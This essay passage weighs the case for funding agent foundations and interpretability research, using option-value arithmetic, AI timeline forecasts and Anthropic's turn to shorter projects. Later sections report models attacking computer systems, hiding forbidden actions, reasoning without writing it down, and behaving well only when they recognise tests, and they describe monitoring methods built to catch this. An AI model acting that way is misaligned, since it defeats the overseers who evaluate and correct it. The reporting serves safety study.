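### Can anyone judge the work?

Polanyi trusted scientists to judge research close to their own. That works only if they can recognise success. The essay *Agent foundations*, subtitled "not really math, not really science", describes two familiar standards of success. Mathematicians derive theorems from axioms, which need not describe anything real. Scientists look for a simple theory that explains what they observe and correctly predicts something new.

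Agent foundations needs both correct proofs and good models of reasoning. A mathematician can check the proof that a computer could calculate Garrabrant's market prices for mathematical statements. But the proof doesn't show that those prices are a good model of how a real reasoner should think, and no obvious experiment would. The people best able to judge this mostly work in the field, so Weinberg's complaint about panels of specialists applies here too. Open Philanthropy's reviewers could tell whether the papers were technically impressive, but had much more trouble deciding whether they mattered.

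Interpretability researchers have misled themselves even though they can run experiments. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, extra networks that split a model's internal activity into parts that people may be able to understand. The researchers improved their score for how accurately the parts could be recombined into the original activity, but later admitted that they didn't know what a better score meant. They learned much more by trying the method on practical tasks. For example, they had expected it to help them build classifiers that were better on unfamiliar data, and it mostly didn't.

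The team now wants every project to pass an outside test, such as predicting what change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving people. Agent foundations could adopt a similar rule and ask theorists to predict something about a trained network, as Shai did. But the rule would exclude some good theory, such as Shannon's proof that good codes exist.

### What if the result comes too late?

An option is worthless if its owner learns too late to use it. A theory of how to build safe AI is worth much less once somebody has built dangerous AI, whereas a discovery about distant galaxies loses little by coming late. In the option example, a study costing 10 had a 10 percent chance of revealing an opportunity worth 300, so its expected gain was 30 before subtracting the cost. If the result counts only when it arrives in time, and the chance of that is q, the study's expected net gain is 30q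 − 10, which is positive only if q is more than one third.

Forecasters disagree widely about how much time is left. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They mean AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

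*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives a much longer forecast. Respondents estimated when most of the survey's panel would agree that AI can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave this an 80 percent chance before 2100. If it does happen, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records, gave a median of 2047.

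These forecasts imply very different values for the study:

| Study finishes | Forecast | Chance of being in time | Value of study |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | Lifland and colleagues | 35–65% | 0.5 to 9.5 |
| 2039 | Forecasting Research Institute | 75% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute | 50% | 5 |
| 2065 | Forecasting Research Institute | 25% | −2.5 |

The lower three rows assume that the AI arrives this century. All four assume that engineers could use the result immediately. If they needed two years to build it into a working system, the study would have to finish two years sooner.

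Even a project lasting until the 2050s can be worthwhile on the experts' forecast. On the short forecast, a one-year study might just be worthwhile, but a ten-year study would almost certainly be wasted. A funder who is unsure which forecast is right can weight each by its probability. Suppose a project finishing in 2039 has a 75 percent chance of being in time if the experts are right and no chance if the short forecast is right. To consider the project worthwhile, the funder would need to put the chance that the experts are right above about 44 percent.

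### How much should a funder trust the forecasts?

The AI Futures Project, the group that published the short forecast, has often changed its mind. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that one member's median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported little further change in August, though they acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in their original method.

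The large change in November followed an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had implied less than a 4 percent chance of so large an effect by November. Another report could surprise them again, in either direction.

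The long forecast has problems too. The Forecasting Research Institute conducted its survey in April and May, long before METR's estimate. It also asked the panel to predict the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026. The median answers were between three and four hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model that had already reached three hours and six minutes. One measure of programming skill is weak evidence about 2050, but the panel seems to have underestimated the speed of recent progress.

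A funder should therefore give the short forecast more weight now than in June. That makes it hard to justify a project that will be useful only if it runs until the 2040s. There is still a case for continuing some slow research at a small scale, as long as the long forecast has a reasonable chance of being right. But practical work that finishes next year could help under either forecast, so slow research has to offer a larger benefit to compete with it.

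Theorists have faced this problem for some time. In an older discussion of *Idealized Agents Are Approximate Causal Mirrors*, one researcher set a "semi-arbitrary" deadline of 2030 for solving alignment through agent foundations. Someone replied that 2030 already seemed rather late.

### When there may be no second try

The best reply to the deadline argument is that some problems have to be understood before anyone can safely attempt them. Engineers could build steam engines without a theory and learn to make boilers safer partly by investigating explosions. But if the first serious failure of a very capable AI were catastrophic, nobody would be in a position to learn from it. Practical research that improves each system after studying the last one would then be least reliable for the systems where it mattered most.

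This argument also holds only if weaker systems won't teach researchers enough about the dangerous ones, and if a theory would apply to the dangerous ones without having been tested on them. Both assumptions are doubtful. Google DeepMind's team expects that if dangerous AI arrives soon, it will look fairly similar to today's language models, in which case experiments on those models are useful preparation. An untested theory could also fail the first time it is applied to a dangerous system.

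People who work on alignment disagree about this. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one argued that many small improvements could greatly reduce the risk, and that the vast majority of progress happens this way. The researcher who had mentioned Newton thought much of the field had given up on understanding intelligence before learning what such an understanding would look like.

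If the no-second-try argument and the short forecast are both right, funding theory is an inadequate response, because a theory that takes twenty years to develop won't help if only one year is left. Slowing AI development would help more, and it would also make the theory more valuable by making it more likely to arrive in time. MIRI put its effort into campaigning for a halt for much the same reason, and Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

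### Could theory make the problem worse?

The option argument also assumes that the most a funder can lose is the cost of the study. That is roughly true of most basic research, but a better theory of reasoning might help people build more capable AI, and a funder who stopped paying for the work couldn't withdraw results that others had already read. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* likewise argues that interpretability methods good enough to improve safety could also improve AI's abilities.

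If the study in the example has a 50 percent chance of arriving in time, it is worth 5. An expected harm of more than 5 from faster AI development would then make it worse than no study. The study could also shorten its own deadline. If its early results brought powerful AI forward and cut the study's chance of being in time from 50 to 30 percent, its value would fall from 5 to −1.

Another commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asked whether curiosity had caused the danger from AI, since it drove much of the field's progress until commercial motives took over. Someone replied that early AI researchers were trying to understand thinking, and that the field put this aside when deep learning let it pursue measurable performance. If so, the most powerful systems came from people who went ahead without a theory of thinking. That makes agent foundations look safer, but it also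 suggests that engineers may not need it.

The theories produced so far are probably too far from practice to have sped up AI much, and for the same reason they are less likely to help with safety. MIRI's secrecy after 2018 limited the risk of speeding up AI, but it also kept outsiders from using the results. A funder could instead have results reviewed before publication, as long as someone is competent to review them.

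### Should theorists wait for AI to do the work?

AI can now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, as the Fields medallists acknowledged in September 2026. This could make slow theoretical research much faster, and it could also make it look wasteful to pay people to do that research now.

Suppose AI will soon be able to do the study at a cost of 1 instead of 10. Waiting is then worth 30 times the chance that the delayed study finishes in time, minus 1. If starting now gives a 50 percent chance of finishing in time, the study is worth 5 today, and waiting is better as long as the delayed study's chance is above 20 percent. A large fall in cost can therefore justify waiting even when it makes finishing in time much less likely. Waiting may even raise the chance, if AI finishes in a week what would have taken people years.

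But AI can prove a theorem only after somebody has stated it, and in agent foundations, stating it is often the hard part. *My research agenda in agent foundations* says that researchers in the field don't yet understand even the basic objects they study. Before asking AI to prove that a system contains no agent, someone has to define an agent in a way that matches what people are worried about. Similarly, the main idea in logical induction was a definition of reasonable prices. Once someone has written down that definition, finding prices that satisfy it is the kind of problem AI is good at.

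AI may also learn to choose good definitions. Someone would still have to judge them, and a thousand plausible definitions would burden a field with so few qualified judges. A company could use AI to sort them, but it would then be relying on AI's judgement about how to make AI trustworthy.

AI that can do this research may also arrive very shortly before AI that makes the research urgent. Lifland and colleagues think that AI researchers better than any human and AI better than top experts at almost everything could both arrive by the end of 2027. Companies could create more time by pausing. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, interprets Anthropic's plan as building the most capable AI it can control, then using its lead over competitors to pause and work on alignment. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. Even very fast AI researchers would do better in that month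 with carefully stated problems than with vague ones.

It makes sense to pay people now to define problems, and to leave long proofs for AI where possible. This would cost much less than funding whole research programmes, and it would keep some people in the field who could judge the results. The case is weaker for funding anyone whose definitions have led nowhere after many years, because with a bad definition AI would only speed up proofs about the wrong subject.

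### Would it be worth knowing anyway?

If knowledge is worth pursuing for its own sake, research can be justified even if its results come too late to be useful. The nature of reasoning is an old and interesting question, and work that could answer it well would deserve support even if it had no effect on AI. By this standard, agent foundations is as respectable as number theory or much of philosophy, and it is easier to explain to the public than most modern mathematics.

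But the argument would justify only the kind of support those subjects get. Agent foundations would have to compete with them for academic posts and small grants, with no special claim on money meant to prevent a catastrophe. The defence also works poorly for a foundation like Open Philanthropy, which discouraged proposals partly because the subject's intellectual appeal exceeded its results. A patron of learning would count that appeal as a benefit, but it made this funder suspect that researchers were choosing problems for the wrong reasons.

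The pleasure of understanding a theory of reasoning would have to be weighed against any risk that the theory might bring dangerous AI closer. Most people who defend useless knowledge assume that it is harmless.

### Anthropic turns to shorter projects

Anthropic's interpretability team is a test case for these arguments because it had the money, expertise and access to pursue a long research programme. It aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts work together. A 2023 essay on the team's site, Transformer Circuits Thread, said the team was concentrating on superposition, the idea that a network uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts when it has too few neurons to represent each concept separately. The essay acknowledged that working on foundations had often made it harder to see how the team would reach its longer-term goals.

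On 3 December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team had moved mainly to work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was a concern that models will do more of their thinking without writing it down, making it harder for people to catch problems by reading what models write. Anthropic had found that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team also needed to investigate why models had attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take.

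Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to develop and use monitoring methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that translates this activity into text. One copy of a model learns to describe a pattern of internal activity in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the pattern from the description. If the second copy succeeds, the description must contain information about the pattern. During tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this.

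The training doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are true, so researchers have to check them by other methods. But the descriptions can be useful even if no one has a full theory of the network.

Google DeepMind's team had drawn a similar lesson from an earlier Anthropic experiment. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rate of bad behaviour fell to zero, apparently because it recognised the tests. By comparing a single pair of prompts, researchers found a pattern of activity associated with that recognition. When they subtracted the pattern, the rate rose to about 8 percent. According to Google DeepMind, sparse autoencoders, on which the field had spent much effort, did no better.

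Anthropic's decision is good evidence that long projects look less attractive to people who expect rapid progress and face urgent problems, but weaker evidence that the projects were a mistake. A company must deal with the faults of the models it sells, so we would expect it to favour work that helps with them. Bush's advisers feared that applied research would drive out pure research, and here it partly did. Outside funders may therefore have more reason than before to pay for ambitious interpretability.

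The team still plans basic research on how models think and generalise. Google DeepMind describes a project that Lindsey supervised, in which researchers spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is. They found a pattern of activity that seemed to represent it, and only then thought of practical tests. Bell Labs similarly chose fields for their usefulness and gave its scientists freedom within them.

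Anthropic may also have changed course just as the original problem was becoming easier. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argued in December 2025 that researchers were finding simpler and more accurate explanations of how networks work, and that a full understanding would make it easier to find the cause of a fault. One reader objected that no human mind could hold all the detail inside a modern AI system.

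Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for a network that had helped convince much of the field, including him, of the idea. Researchers could interpret only a few of the neurons in the network's last layer. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of them were easy to interpret. If he is right, researchers spent years building tools to untangle networks that they could have studied directly. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, replied that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether this holds for those companies' models, because the designs are secret, though some of it probably does.

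Cammarata works for Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, so some of this research still has private funding. Ambitious interpretability can attract that funding because even a partial explanation of a network may help someone find a fault in it. There has so far been no comparable commercial demand for incomplete theories of ideal reasoning.
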